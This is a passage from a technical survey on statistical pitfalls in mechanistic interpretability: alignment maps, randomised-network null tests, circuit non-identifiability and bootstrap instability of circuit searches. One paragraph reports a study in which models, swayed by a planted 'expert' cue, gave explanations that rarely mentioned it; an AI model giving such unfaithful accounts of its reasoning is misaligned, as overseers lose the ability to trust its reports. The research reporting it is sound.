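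Makelov and colleagues and Wu and colleagues disagree about what to call a route that exists in the weights but is unused. In the two-dimensional example, swapping (1, 1)/√2 raises b by 1 and swapping (1, −1)/√2 lowers it by 1. One could say the component holds two copies of the variable whose effects always cancel. Makelov and colleagues concede that this description is mathematically possible, and that a change of basis in their toy network makes the illusory direction look like the faithful one. They think it unlikely for language models, because it would require near-perfect cancellation in one MLP layer after another, and because a random layer has the same property. Wu and colleagues would treat a well-supported case as an interesting discovery about latent causal structure. Jørgensen, Gresele and Weichwald's *What Is Causal About Causal Models and Representations?* (2025) also makes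 the answer depend on the definition of causality, according to a later paper by Sutter, Minder and colleagues, *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025).

The definition matters less for a claim about circuits, because a circuit diagram describes what the model does on the task. If the diagram includes an edge through the layer 8 MLP because of this swap, it is wrong about ordinary prompts, even if the weights would permit such an edge.

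### Any algorithm, any network

DAS restricts the alignment map, the function that gives activations new coordinates, to rotations and reflections. The definition of causal abstraction allows any invertible function. Sutter and colleagues proved that without this restriction a perfect alignment exists between any algorithm and any network, given five assumptions:

1. The possible inputs are countable, as finite strings of text are.
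2. Different inputs produce different activations in every layer.
3. In every layer, each possible output has some activation vector that would produce it.
4. Each of the algorithm's variables can have a neuron of its own, in an order that fits the order of computation, with at least one neuron to spare in every layer.
5. The network solves the task.

The theorem covers interventions that give variables values they could take on some input, as DAS does.

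The proof essentially builds a lookup table. Under the second assumption, an activation vector identifies its input, so a sufficiently complicated map can compute the variable's value, store it in one coordinate and keep the input's identity in the others. After a swap, the coordinates hold the base input's identity and the source's value. The third assumption guarantees that some activation vector yields the answer the algorithm gives for this combination, and the inverse map can send the coordinates to that vector. When the source and base have the same value, the swap changes nothing and the inverse map must return the original vector. The network's own answer must then already be right, which is why the proof needs the fifth assumption. The construction never depends on how the network reaches its answers.

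### Learned maps on untrained networks

Sutter and colleagues tested whether gradient descent could find such maps by replacing the rotation with a reversible residual network, whose layers can be inverted exactly. They also tested networks that cannot do the task, which the theorem does not cover.

They began with hierarchical equality in small networks with 16 units per layer. In trained networks, rotations gave much lower IIA in the third layer than in earlier layers for the two equality-based algorithms. With a ten-layer reversible network as the map, IIA was nearly perfect in every layer, so the earlier conclusion about where the network stores its equality variables depended on the kind of map. In untrained networks, the most complex map reached an IIA of over 80% in the best of five runs, compared with about 50% by chance. Geiger and colleagues' linear search had failed to raise IIA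 in small random networks, so the map's extra flexibility seems to have produced the high IIA.

The second set of experiments used the IOI task and Pythia models with 31 million to 410 million parameters. The algorithm had one variable, whether the names followed the ABAB or the ABBA pattern. Only the two largest models learn the task, yet the non-linear maps aligned the algorithm perfectly with randomly initialised models of every size. The 410-million-parameter model starts to learn the task at around training step 3,000, but an eight-layer map gave nearly perfect IIA at every checkpoint, including initialisation. One- and two-layer maps reached that level later in training. With linear maps, IIA roughly followed the model's accuracy on the task and was close to perfect only in the fully trained model.

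These scores cannot mean that the untrained models learned the task. When the base and the source are the same prompt, the swap leaves the activation unchanged and the model gives its usual wrong answer. The high IIA must come from pairs of different prompts, where the map can use both activations to steer the model to the right name.

One result fits the theorem less well. IIA stayed around 50% for the algorithm that stores the first object's identity, even with the non-linear map. Sutter and colleagues attribute this to the map having too little capacity, since further experiments suggested that the activations contain the object's identity. In practice, a flexible map may still fit some algorithms better than others.

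### Existence, generalisation and linearity

The theorem shows that a perfect map exists, but a search with limited data may never find it. Sutter and colleagues describe the map in their proof as extreme overfitting. They also found that when the IOI training and test sets shared no names, the learned map had a low IIA on the test set. Makelov and colleagues' residual-stream direction passed a similar test in GPT-2 small, with an IIA of 74.8% on new names.

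This is a good defence of alignment search only if researchers run the harder test, which withholds from training something the map could memorise, such as the names. The near-perfect scores for random Pythia models also came from held-out data, so an ordinary split between training and test examples did not expose the problem.

A second defence is to keep the map linear. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) notes that neuroscientists also commonly use linear mappings between brain activity and the features of computational models. It reports no known example of a causal variable with a non-linear representation in a pretrained large language model, though it cites examples in small recurrent networks trained to repeat sequences. The transformer architecture also favours linear maps, because components read the residual stream through linear projections, so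 a variable in a linear subspace is directly available to the next component. If extracting a variable takes an eight-layer network, the model's own components may be unable to access it.

Still, the lack of known examples is weak evidence because most searches use linear maps. Sutter and colleagues find it intuitive that linear maps are the better guide in Pythia, since IIA with these maps follows the model's accuracy, but they say they cannot justify this formally. Even with linear maps, IIA was sometimes higher than the model's accuracy, which suggests these maps may also partly learn the task.

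Researchers who work with probes face the same trade-off between complexity and accuracy. Besides Hewitt and Liang's control tasks, they have tried plotting accuracy against complexity and measuring how short a description of a probe and its errors can be. None of these methods has settled how much complexity to allow. For alignment maps, comparing trained and untrained networks at each level of complexity at least shows where the method stops being useful. In the 410-million-parameter Pythia model, linear maps clearly separate the trained network from the untrained one, but the eight-layer map scores about the same on both.

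### Linear maps can also join unrelated features

*Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) finds that linearity is not a complete safeguard. It describes linear maps that join a direction separating inputs by one feature to a direction controlling an unrelated output. Makelov and colleagues' illusion is a special case in which the model ignores the first direction and the second is normally inactive. A parasite feature needs neither condition. The model can use both directions, as long as it does not connect them.

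The paper distinguishes rotations from the larger class of invertible linear maps, which can also stretch. In the two-dimensional example, suppose the output changes only when b exceeds 3. Swapping a rotated coordinate raises b by at most 1, so it can't change the output. With the coordinates 5a + b and a, swapping the first takes it from −5 to 5 while a stays at −1, so b becomes 10 and the output changes.

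The paper's theorem states when stretching is enough. Let the two classes of input lie beyond ±d along the separating direction, and let the output change beyond ±s along the steering direction. A swap between classes may have to move the activation by m + s, where m is the largest steering value that occurs naturally. The classes differ by at least 2d, so the map must stretch this difference by a factor of about (m + s)/2d. The same factor magnifies differences within a class, and these must not push the activation across a threshold. A suitable map exists if

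gap/spread > (m + s)/2d,

where the gap is the smallest distance from a natural activation to a steering threshold and the spread is the largest difference within a class along the separating direction. The two directions must also not coincide. The paper proves a similar theorem for rotations under stricter conditions.

The experiments used maps only slightly more flexible than a rotation. These maps rotated the activations and then applied a linear map to two coordinates. One task deliberately used a rule that English does not have, so a good fit would be a false positive. The map had to make Pythia-1B use a singular verb after a masculine subject and a plural verb after a feminine one, as in "The woman next to the counter are". Rotations had some effect, and the more flexible maps had a strong effect across layers.

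The other task was addition in Llama-3.1-8B, where the hypothesised variable records whether the units digits sum to more than 9. For example, 27 + 64 requires a carry and 18 + 11 does not, so swapping in the second sum's value should change the first answer from 91 to 81. Unlike the nonsense rule, addition with a carry is an algorithm a researcher might seriously propose. Earlier researchers had failed to align this variable using rotations, but the more flexible map succeeded.

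The researchers checked what the map had captured by moving activations around its two-dimensional space and recording the output. The prompts separated along one diagonal and the output changed along the other, so both classes of prompt started in the region where the answer stayed the same. With genuine subject-verb agreement, each class already lay in the region that produced its own verb form. The carry direction could also shift the answer by amounts other than 10, which a carry should not do.

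Removing the learned two-dimensional subspace lowered accuracy on addition from 99.1% to 98.8%, while removing random subspaces of the same size left it at 99.12% ± 0.13. The drop is slightly larger than for a typical random subspace, but 0.3 percentage points is too small for a variable the model relies on. The paper acknowledges that the model might hold the same information elsewhere or compensate for the loss. The case for parasitism is therefore stronger for the nonsense rule than for the carry, because a carry and a change of 10 are connected in arithmetic.

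### Which control exposes which failure

Each control removes only some of the ways in which a search can create an effect.

| Source of the high score | A control that should expose it | A control that could miss it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The swap opens a dormant route through one component | Randomise that component alone and rerun the search | A fully untrained network, where nothing later has learned to read the signal |
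| The map works out the answer itself | Rerun the search on a fully untrained network | A random subspace that had no training |
| The map joins a feature to an unrelated output | Fit a causal model known to be false to the trained network | An untrained network, which lacks the learned output direction |
| The map memorises its examples | Test on new names and templates | Held-out prompts that reuse the training names |

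The false causal model has to be a credible alternative to the true one, unlike shuffled labels. The rule linking gender to verb number qualifies because the transformer has both a gender feature and a verb-number output.

A control is informative only if its search uses the same class of map as the main result. If a researcher aligned the trained 410-million-parameter Pythia model with an eight-layer map and the untrained one with a rotation, the large gap in scores would look like evidence of learned structure, even though the eight-layer map scores nearly as well on the untrained model. The number of swapped coordinates has to match too, since IIA rose in Sutter and colleagues' small networks as they swapped more of them.

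The training budget includes the number of examples, optimisation steps and random restarts, as well as the choice of layer. Suppose scores from searches on untrained networks roughly follow a bell curve, with a mean of 0.55 and a standard deviation of 0.05. The best of ten searches would average about 0.63. Comparing the best of ten searches on the trained network with a single search on an untrained one would therefore show an average gap of about 0.08 even if training had added nothing. Using the same number of steps for both may also put the untrained network at a disadvantage if the researcher tuned the learning rate only on the trained one. The untrained network should get its own tuning, with the same number of attempts.

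## Networks with randomised weights as the null hypothesis

Conmy and colleagues used scrambled networks to check ACDC, and Geiger and colleagues used untrained ones to check DAS. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* turns such checks into a significance test that could apply to almost any method of explaining a network. The title refers to a 2009 study in which Bennett, Miller and Wolford put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations and asked it to judge their emotions. The standard analysis of the time found spots in the salmon's brain whose activity appeared to follow the photographs, because it tested each of the many small cubes that make up a scan without correcting for the number of tests.

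### When a correction is not enough

The paper uses "dead salmon" narrowly, for cases where a researcher runs a full analysis on a system that cannot contain the mechanism in question and still gets an explanation. Its example is the untrained BERT from the first section, run on 300 film-review sentences. A correction for multiple comparisons should remove the correlations in that example.

The same exhibit includes a probe, trained on each layer's activations to predict whether the review is positive. Its accuracy on held-out sentences is above chance. A correction would probably not remove this result, because the activations do contain information the probe can use. Even an untrained BERT gives each word its own vector, and averaging these vectors over a sentence preserves some information about which words it contained. A probe can then learn that "terrible" tends to appear in negative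 reviews. Its accuracy therefore doesn't show that BERT works out the sentiment.

The paper calls its example the easy case because a correction removes it, but that seems right only for the correlations. In the cases it calls harder, an effect is large compared with chance but not compared with a randomised network.

### The test step by step

1. Choose the method to test, such as a probe or a circuit search, and a score for how well its explanation fits the network. For circuits, the score could be faithfulness.
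2. Run the method on the trained network and record the score.
3. Choose a way of randomising the network that keeps its architecture but destroys the mechanism, and create B randomised versions.
4. Run the method from scratch on each version, and score each new explanation on the network it came from.
5. Count how many of these scores are at least as good as the trained network's, and convert the count into a p-value with the formula from the first section.

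Step 4 adds a control that Conmy and colleagues' check of ACDC lacked. This control is harder to beat because a circuit from a randomised network only has to reproduce that network's own behaviour.

According to the paper, no false findings ("dead salmons") can remain if all the weights are randomised. This is too strong, because a test at the 0.05 level still lets through up to 5% of them. Passing the test also shows only that training raised the score, so the explanation could still be wrong about what the network learned.

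### Three probing experiments

The paper applies the test to linear probes, with 100 randomised networks each time.

| What the probe predicts | Model | What is random in the null | Compared with guessing | Compared with randomised networks |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Whether a review is positive | BERT | The whole model | Large effects in every layer | No layer significantly better |
| Each word's part of speech | BERT | The whole model | Large effects | Only the middle layers better, with much smaller effects |
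| A place's latitude and longitude | Pythia-160M | Everything except the token embeddings | z ≈ 100 for the embeddings alone | z ≈ 25 in the final layers |

The third experiment shows most clearly that a comparison with guessing can mislead. The probe explains about 45% of the variation in the coordinates from token embeddings alone, which are the vectors that encode words before any layer has processed them. It still explains about 38% after the embeddings have passed through random layers. A researcher who compared the last layer only with guessing would credit the transformer's layers with geographical knowledge that was mostly in the embeddings already.

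The z-scores of 100 and 25 come from different layers and different null distributions, so the drop between them can't be read as a fourfold loss. The paper describes the trained layers' advantage as slight, so the z-score of 25 is presumably large because the randomised networks' scores vary very little.

BERT's advantage over randomised networks on sentiment rises in the later layers, and the test had limited power, so the result doesn't show that BERT's layers lack information about sentiment. With 100 draws, the smallest possible p-value is 0.0099. A Bonferroni correction across BERT's 12 layers requires 0.0042, so no layer could have passed. Under Benjamini–Hochberg, layers with the smallest possible p-value could pass if at least three layers had it. The paper doesn't mention a correction across layers, an odd omission given its subject.

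None of these experiments involves a circuit, and applying the test to circuits raises a problem. An untrained network's output may hardly depend on the prompt. Replacing its activations with those from a corrupted prompt then changes almost nothing, and even a circuit with no edges reproduces the output. If the score is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, untrained networks will appear to have excellent circuits, and a real circuit in a trained network could score worse. One remedy is to score a circuit of a given size by the fraction it closes of the gap between the empty circuit and the full network. But this fraction is unstable when the gap is near zero, so a milder form of randomisation may be a more useful null.

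### What each null isolates

| What the researcher randomises | What stays intact | What a result must depend on to beat the null |
| --- | --- | --- |
| All weights | Architecture and inputs | Anything the network learned |
| All layers, but not the token embeddings | The learned word vectors | What the layers learned to do with them |
| One block of layers | Every other block | What that block learned |
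| The residual stream at one layer, by a random rotation | All the information at that layer | The match between the directions earlier layers write to and later ones read from |
| Labels | The trained network | The link between inputs and labels |
| Nothing, but training stops early | Whatever the network had learned by then | What later training added |

Some of these nulls cannot test certain methods. A rotation preserves every distance and angle between activation vectors, so a linear probe can undo it and score exactly as before. The same rotation disrupts a circuit, because later heads read from directions that no longer carry the information they use. Reinitialising one block also disrupts the blocks after it, which receive inputs unlike those in training, so a lower score may reflect general damage rather than the loss of one mechanism.

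Checkpoints from a single training run are not independent draws, so counting them does not give a valid p-value. They also have to come from before the network learned the task, because a circuit found at a later checkpoint might be the real one.

The paper notes that several nulls take at most one forward pass to create and that 20 draws can be enough. This doesn't include the compute needed to repeat the search on each draw. Running ACDC on 20 randomised versions of GPT-2 small would take up to about 640,000 edge tests.

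Researchers can also combine nulls. *What Topological and Geometric Structure Do Biological Foundation Models Learn?* (2026), a study of models trained on gene data, describes the choice of null as one of its most consequential decisions. Its weakest null shuffles each feature across genes. A stricter one shuffles the labels that mark regulatory links, but only among gene pairs that have similar numbers of connections and whose activity is correlated to a similar degree. The strictest threshold is the highest 95th percentile across all the nulls. A circuit that beats untrained networks but not networks with one random block would fail such a threshold.

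### Why the search has to run again

A circuit found by search should easily beat random edge sets, as the first section explained. Suppose a network has no special structure for a task, and the scores of its 200-edge circuits follow a bell curve. A search that effectively compares 1,000 of them will return one that scores, on average, about 3.2 standard deviations above the mean. This circuit looks highly significant compared with random edge sets, but it is average among the circuits that the same search finds in randomised networks.

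*What Would Falsify It?* (Eftekharizadeh, 2026) gives an example with real models. The experiment used multiple-choice questions, each preceded by a sentence claiming that an expert chose a particular wrong option. In three models, this cue raised the rate of choosing that option by 64 to 68 percentage points, but the models' later explanations rarely mentioned it. Eftekharizadeh asked whether the computation behind the explanation still used the cue.

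In one model, a learned direction in the activations recovered the cue accurately (R² = 0.95). In all three seeds, intervening on this direction changed the explanation's next-word probabilities more than intervening on a random direction with matched geometry. Eftekharizadeh then scrambled the cue labels and repeated the fitting procedure. The new direction, which could not represent the cue, reproduced 61% to 76% of the effect. Most of the effect therefore came from fitting a direction to the activations, regardless of whether the labels were correct. The comparison with a random direction did not reveal this because the random direction had not been fitted.

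Eftekharizadeh also measured how much each intervention changed the activations, since directions of equal length can produce changes of different sizes. A fourth model passed the scrambled-label test on one measure, but the interventions changed its activations by unequal amounts, so the pass is hard to interpret.

### Testing edges on the prompts that selected them

Selection also inflates results when researchers use the same prompts to find edges and to test them. Suppose 1,000 edges have no true effect, and their measured effects differ only because of noise in the choice of prompts. If a researcher keeps the 50 with the largest measured effects, those effects will average about 2.1 standard errors above zero. On new prompts, the average will fall back to zero. An ordinary p-value from the original prompts will be too small, because it is valid only if the researcher chose the edges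 before seeing the data.

Statisticians call this double dipping. *Inference conditional on selection* (2026) traces warnings about it to the 1940s and notes that it remains common in neuroscience, genomics and ecology. *The Look-Elsewhere Effect in Searches for New Physics* (2026) describes the same problem in clinical trials, where a treatment with no overall effect can appear to work in a subgroup that researchers picked from the data.

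The simplest solution is to find the edges on some of the data and test them on the rest. An even split makes the standard error in the test about 1.4 times as large as it would be with all the data. This is a serious problem in a clinical trial, but much less so for a task like name-picking, where templates can generate as many prompts as the researcher wants.

Another solution is to widen the confidence intervals. Asiaee (2026), in *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, gives an interval for any score between 0 and 1, based on n random tests. With probability at least 1 − δ, the true average lies within √(ln(2/δ)/(2n)) of the measured one. If the researcher picks the best of K circuits, a Bonferroni correction replaces δ with δ/K. Asiaee also gives intervals that stay valid if a researcher keeps checking the results and stops once they look good.

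The correction is surprisingly small. With 2,000 prompts and δ = 0.05, the margin for a single circuit is 0.03. GPT-2 small has roughly 3 × 10²⁸ possible sets of 26 heads, and correcting for all of them raises the margin only to 0.13, because K appears inside a logarithm. A circuit with an average score of 0.9 would therefore have a true average of at least 0.77 however the researcher had found it, so luck in the choice of prompts can't explain such a score.

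A circuit can pass a test on held-out prompts because of luck in the weights. A random network has fixed weights, so if some path through it happens to carry a useful signal, the path will carry it on new prompts too. Makelov and colleagues found this with distributed alignment search (DAS), where a direction learned in a random MLP changed GPT-2's answers on prompts from an unseen template. Correcting for the number of circuits can't expose this problem either. A researcher has to repeat the search on other randomised networks to find out how often such paths occur.

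A trained model is a single network, so it offers no second sample of weights to test on. *Post-selection inference with a single realization of a network* (2025) studies a related problem in statistics, where researchers observe one network with random edges and use it both to choose a question and to answer it. It cites a suggestion to divide the nodes in two, which splits the edges into separate sets for choosing the question and answering it. Such a split is unlikely to work for a transformer circuit, because the circuit's edges function only in combination.

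### Many explanations can pass

Even if a circuit beats every null, other circuits may do equally well. Asiaee's results for the IOI task show this on a small scale. Copying the activations of three heads from the clean prompt into the corrupted run recovered 96.4% of the logit difference, and copying those of 13 heads recovered 97.2%, each with a margin of about half a percentage point. More data would make both figures more precise but wouldn't show which set of heads is the mechanism. Asiaee calls the problem of precision estimation and the problem of finding the mechanism identification, and claims to solve only estimation.

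Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, counted the competing explanations in networks small enough to search exhaustively. Their main example has two hidden layers of three neurons and computes XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two binary inputs is 1. They ran every possible circuit with the rest of the network removed and called a circuit perfect if it made no errors. For each perfect circuit, they listed the ways of assigning logic gates to its neurons that fit the activations. They also started from two algorithms for XOR and looked for groups of neurons that matched the algorithms' variables under interchange interventions.

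| What they counted in the XOR network | Number |
| --- | --- |
| Perfect circuits | 85 |
| Consistent interpretations per circuit, on average | 535.8 |
| Circuit and interpretation pairs | 45,543 |
| Alignments of the two algorithms with an IIA of 1 | 159 |

Both algorithms aligned perfectly with the network, so a perfect IIA was not enough to tell which one the network used. When the hidden layers went from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit-based explanations rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of perfect alignments from 8 to 3,700. Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one perfect alignment, and none had exactly one circuit-based explanation. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced these numbers, but only up to four gates.

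Some of these explanations may conflict less than one would expect from the totals, because adding a useless connection to a perfect circuit can give another perfect circuit, and few researchers would consider the two rival theories. The networks were also tiny and were not transformers. In a larger network trained to tell handwritten zeros from ones, Méloux and colleagues found 3,209 valid circuits in the last few layers alone. So the problem can persist in a larger network with real images, though those last layers had only three neurons each.

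A comparison with randomised networks would not distinguish between the 85 circuits, because they all have the same perfect score and would all pass or all fail. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* gives an example in which intervening on individual nodes can separate such circuits. A network copies its input X, which is 0 or 1, to two nodes, A and B, and outputs 1 if either node is 1. Either node alone gives the right answer when the other is set to 0, so the circuits {A}, {B} and {A, B} are all perfectly faithful. Setting A to 1 when X is 0 rules out {B}, because the network outputs 1 but {B}, which leaves A out, predicts 0. The equivalent intervention on B rules out {A}, so only {A, B} remains.

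Faithfulness could not distinguish these circuits because it was tested only by removing everything outside the circuit. Wang and colleagues' completeness criterion also removes parts of the circuit itself, so it can detect missing backup heads. In a large network, nobody knows in advance which interventions would distinguish the competing circuits.

### Objections to the statistical approach

There are two arguments against the view, which some researchers may hold, that these failures are faults of particular methods and that better methods will fix them. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* argues that many of the fixes so far, such as less powerful probes and random baselines, are themselves statistical. The stronger argument is that Méloux and colleagues checked every circuit in the XOR network, so no improved search could have found a better one by the same criterion. Better methods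 could still help by changing the criterion.

A realist holds that the network runs one particular algorithm, which interpretability should discover. The paper does not reject this position, but points out that a realist still needs evidence that singles out that algorithm, which is what identifiability requires. The realist is right in the two-node example, because the network has two copies of the signal and the right intervention shows this.

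Others would choose the simplest explanation. This would eliminate circuits with useless connections, but it fails in the two-node example. {A} and {B} are equally simple, and swapping the nodes leaves the network unchanged, so no rule that treats the nodes alike can choose between them. Choosing the simplest explanation would also rule out {A, B}, the correct answer. Méloux and colleagues add that one extra node is a poor reason to dismiss an entirely different explanation.

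Another option is to give up on uniqueness. Méloux and colleagues discuss the view that an explanation is good enough if it helps people predict and control the network, and they compare rival circuits to the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian versions of classical mechanics, which make the same predictions. The comparison is weak for circuits because {A} and {B} make different predictions about what happens when someone changes A, and a person who relied on the wrong one to control the network would fail.

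### Proposals for reporting

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recommends that researchers state which behaviour and interventions their explanation covers, which nulls they used, how large the remaining errors are and how uncertain the result is. If several explanations fit equally well, it recommends reporting all of them. These recommendations don't apply to exploratory work, which is meant to generate hypotheses. This exception is reasonable as long as nobody later presents the exploratory result as a test.

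Lin and Liu (2026), in *Position*, make the narrower demand that researchers who claim to have found a cause should state this in the abstract and name the strategy that supports the claim. They should also list their assumptions in a numbered section, say how each core assumption could fail, and explain how the conclusions would change if it did. Lin and Liu borrow the idea from econometrics, and their slogan is "validation is not identification". For example, a patching effect shows that an intervention changed the output, but not that the change went through the proposed pathway.

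Lin and Liu support the proposal with two audits. In the first, none of ten well-known papers had a section on these assumptions, and five used a score such as faithfulness as causal evidence without separating it from the assumptions it requires. Lin and Liu selected the ten papers deliberately, and one person coded them. The second audit found no such section in 30 papers, but its coders read only abstracts and basic details such as the venue. They could not have seen a section in the main text, so this result is almost meaningless.

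Lin and Liu also apply their protocol to the IOI circuit. The first assumption they would list is that the circuit includes every pathway for the task. Wang and colleagues had already tested a similar assumption with their completeness criterion, and reported that the circuit failed the hardest version of the test. The second assumption is that patching does not activate pathways the model normally leaves unused, and it better illustrates what disclosing assumptions could add.

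Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, propose five principles, one of which separates causal relevance from causal role. Disabling a component can show that it matters, but several accounts of what it does may fit the same effect. They recommend deriving predictions from one account, including which quantities should stay the same. Wang and colleagues did this in part for the S-inhibition heads, when they changed the position and the identity of the repeated name separately. Comparisons with random edges or random weights cannot replace this kind of experiment, because they test only whether the components matter more than expected by chance.

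*A Statistical Framework for Mechanistic Claims in Neural Networks* (Bugaud) makes the most demanding proposal, the Predict–Intervene–Validate pipeline. Researchers first derive a prediction from the proposed mechanism, register it, and test it on models they have not yet examined. They then intervene on the mechanism at several strengths, with controls. Finally, they check whether the claim holds under new conditions without adjusting any settings.

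Bugaud tried the pipeline on Elman networks, an older and simpler type of network that processes a sequence one step at a time. Of 15 hypotheses, 13 failed to reach thresholds registered in advance, so the procedure can reject claims. For the mechanism Bugaud studied in detail, predictions on 300 new models had an AUROC of 0.97, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

Training 300 small networks takes little compute compared with training 300 language models. The pipeline also tests claims about a population of models, whereas most published circuits describe a single one. This difference matters for GPT-2 small. One pair of heads is enough for the name task in each of the five Stanford copies but not in OpenAI's original, so a prediction based on the original would have failed on all five copies, even if it was correct for the original.

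## Edges that change when the data are resampled

Testing a circuit on new prompts shows whether it still works there, but not whether the search would choose the same edges from a new sample. An edge's score is an average over the prompts in the sample, and a few unusual ones can determine whether the edge is kept. Suppose an edge changes the output by 2 on one prompt in 50 and does nothing on the rest. Its true average effect is 0.04, and the search keeps edges that average more than 0.05. With a sample of 100 prompts, the search keeps the edge only if at least three of them are the unusual kind, which happens about 32% of the time. The edge does matter on average in those samples, but it passes the cutoff only because they happen to contain more of the unusual prompts than expected.

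Repeating the circuit search on fresh samples shows which edges change with the data. For each condition they test in Pythia models, Bayat Makou and colleagues draw three independent samples and extract a new circuit from each. Other researchers have resampled far more often to measure how unstable the circuits are.

### How EAP-IG scores an edge

Most of these studies use edge attribution patching with integrated gradients (EAP-IG), a method that Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024), in *Have Faith in Faithfulness*, introduced. Exact patching takes a separate run for every edge on every prompt, and GPT-2 small has 32,491 edges by their count. An older method, edge attribution patching (EAP), estimates all the effects at once. For an edge from component u to component v, it computes

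(z′ᵤ − zᵤ) · ∇ᵥL(x),

where zᵤ and z′ᵤ are u's outputs on the clean and corrupted prompts, x is the clean prompt, and ∇ᵥL is the gradient of the loss with respect to v's input. The product estimates how much the loss would rise if the researcher patched the edge.

This estimate assumes that the loss keeps changing at the rate measured on the clean prompt. Suppose the output rises with some activation until the activation reaches 1, then stays flat. If the activation is 3 on the clean prompt and 0 on the corrupted one, patching lowers the output by 1. But the gradient at 3 is zero, so EAP gives the edge a score of 0. EAP-IG averages the gradient over m blends of the two prompts' token embeddings, x and x′:

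(z′ᵤ − zᵤ) · (1/m) Σₖ ∇ᵥL(x′ + (k/m)(x − x′)), for k = 1 to m.

Hanna and colleagues chose m = 5. If the activation moves evenly from 0 to 3, one of the five gradients is non-zero and the score is 0.6, which is better than 0 but still well short of 1.

A greedy search then builds the circuit backwards from the output, adding the connected edges with the largest absolute scores until the circuit has a set number of edges. On six tasks, EAP-IG's circuits were at least as faithful as EAP's. But on the IOI task, both methods' circuits levelled off at a faithfulness of about 0.6 when the score used the logit difference, while circuits from exact patching exceeded 0.8.

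### Overlap and its chance level

The usual measure of agreement between two circuits is the Jaccard index, the number of edges in both divided by the number in either:

J(A, B) = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|.

It is stricter than it looks. Two circuits of 100 edges that share 72 of them have an index of 72/128, or 0.56.

Suppose two random sets each contain a fraction p of all edges. A given edge is in both with probability p² and in at least one with probability 2p − p², so the expected Jaccard index is about p/(2 − p). This is 0.026 for sets with 5% of the edges and about 0.0005 for sets of 30 edges in GPT-2 small. When the circuits differ in size, the index can't exceed the smaller size divided by the larger. If a 28-edge circuit contains every edge of a 10-edge circuit, their index is only 0.36.

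Circuits from the same model often overlap more than chance even when their tasks are unrelated, because some edges, such as the one from the token embeddings to the first MLP layer, are important for many tasks. Hanna and colleagues found that circuits for different tasks often had an edge overlap of 0.05 to 0.15, while chance overlap is at most 0.01 for circuits with 1% to 2% of the edges. Circuits for the same task should therefore overlap more than circuits for different tasks do, as well as more than chance.

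### One hundred resamples

In *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2026) traced the instability from single prompts to finished circuits. They first patched every edge of GPT-2 small exactly, one prompt at a time, to avoid approximation error. Across prompts for the same task, the standard deviation of an edge's effect was often about half its mean. With EAP's estimates, it often exceeded the mean.

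The conclusion that the signal for any given edge is weak applies more to single prompts than to averages. Averaging over 1,000 prompts divides the standard deviation by about 32, so even when a score's standard deviation equals its mean, the average is accurate to about 3%. Edges near the cut-off can still change from sample to sample. If the last edge admitted has an average of 1.00 and the first one excluded has an average of 0.97, with standard deviations equal to their means and independent, roughly bell-shaped errors, the two will swap places in about a quarter of new samples. An edge with an average of 0.5 will almost never be admitted. A 3% difference in score can therefore decide whether an edge is included, and in a greedy search that edge also affects which others can connect.

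Méloux and colleagues tested how much circuits change by making 100 bootstrap datasets, each drawn with replacement from the original prompts. Each dataset leaves out about 37% of the prompts and repeats others. They reran the whole search on each one, on new datasets from the same source, and on reworded prompts. The tasks were IOI, greater-than and subject–verb agreement.

| Task and model | Mean Jaccard, bootstrap | New datasets | Reworded prompts |
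| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Greater-than, Llama-3.2-1B | 0.42 | 0.74 | 0.64 |
| Greater-than, Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | 0.33 | 0.51 | 0.85 |
| IOI, Llama-3.2-1B | 0.39 | 0.86 | 0.88 |
| IOI, Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | 0.34 | 0.76 | 0.74 |
| IOI, GPT-2 small | 0.67 | 0.88 | 0.89 |
| Agreement, Llama-3.2-1B | 0.66 | 0.80 | – |
| Agreement, Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | 0.69 | 0.77 | – |
| Agreement, GPT-2 small | 1.00 | 1.00 | – |
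| Reported average | 0.561 | 0.790 | 0.799 |

All of these are far above chance, and above the usual overlap between different tasks. Méloux and colleagues tentatively propose a stricter standard, a mean overlap of at least 0.8 across 100 or more bootstrap resamples. Only GPT-2 small on agreement meets it, and that result is doubtful because the paper lists a divergence of exactly zero between the circuit's predictions and the model's, yet the two give different answers on 8% of prompts.

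The gap between the first two columns is also odd, because a bootstrap sample should vary about as much as a new dataset of the same size. On IOI, the Llama-3.2-1B circuits disagreed with the model on 66% of prompts in the bootstrap runs but on only 15% in the runs with new datasets. Something else probably differed between these runs, perhaps the amount of data, so 0.561 may reflect more than sampling instability.

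Several of the unstable circuits also reproduced the model's answers poorly. In the bootstrap runs, the Llama circuits for IOI and agreement gave a different answer from the model on 66% to 80% of prompts, and few researchers would publish such a circuit. The greater-than results are more worrying because those circuits disagreed with the model on only about 21% of prompts but still had overlaps of just 0.33 and 0.42.

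Changing the settings had a larger effect than changing the data. In Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, Méloux and colleagues varied the scoring method, the way of averaging and the type of patching. Two of the resulting greater-than circuits, with 10 and 28 edges, shared three edges (a Jaccard index of 0.086). Two IOI circuits, with 9 and 6 edges, shared one. Three shared edges is far more than chance would give, but the two diagrams would still lead readers to largely different explanations. The circuits in each pair had almost the same error, so faithfulness could not be used to choose between them.

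The results look more consistent when many circuits are pooled. Across 330 greater-than circuits found in GPT-2 small with different data and settings, only 464 of the 32,491 edges appeared. The listed frequencies imply an average of at least 30 edges per circuit, and 330 random sets of 30 would have included about 8,500 different edges. The search therefore repeatedly selects from the same small part of the graph, but few edges there appear reliably. The paper's text reports seven edges in over 80% of circuits, although its list shows only four above that level and seven above 70%. The two most common edges run from the eleventh MLP layer to the output and from the tenth to the eleventh, which fits the earlier manual finding that these two layers raise the probability of later years.

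### Edges that change sign

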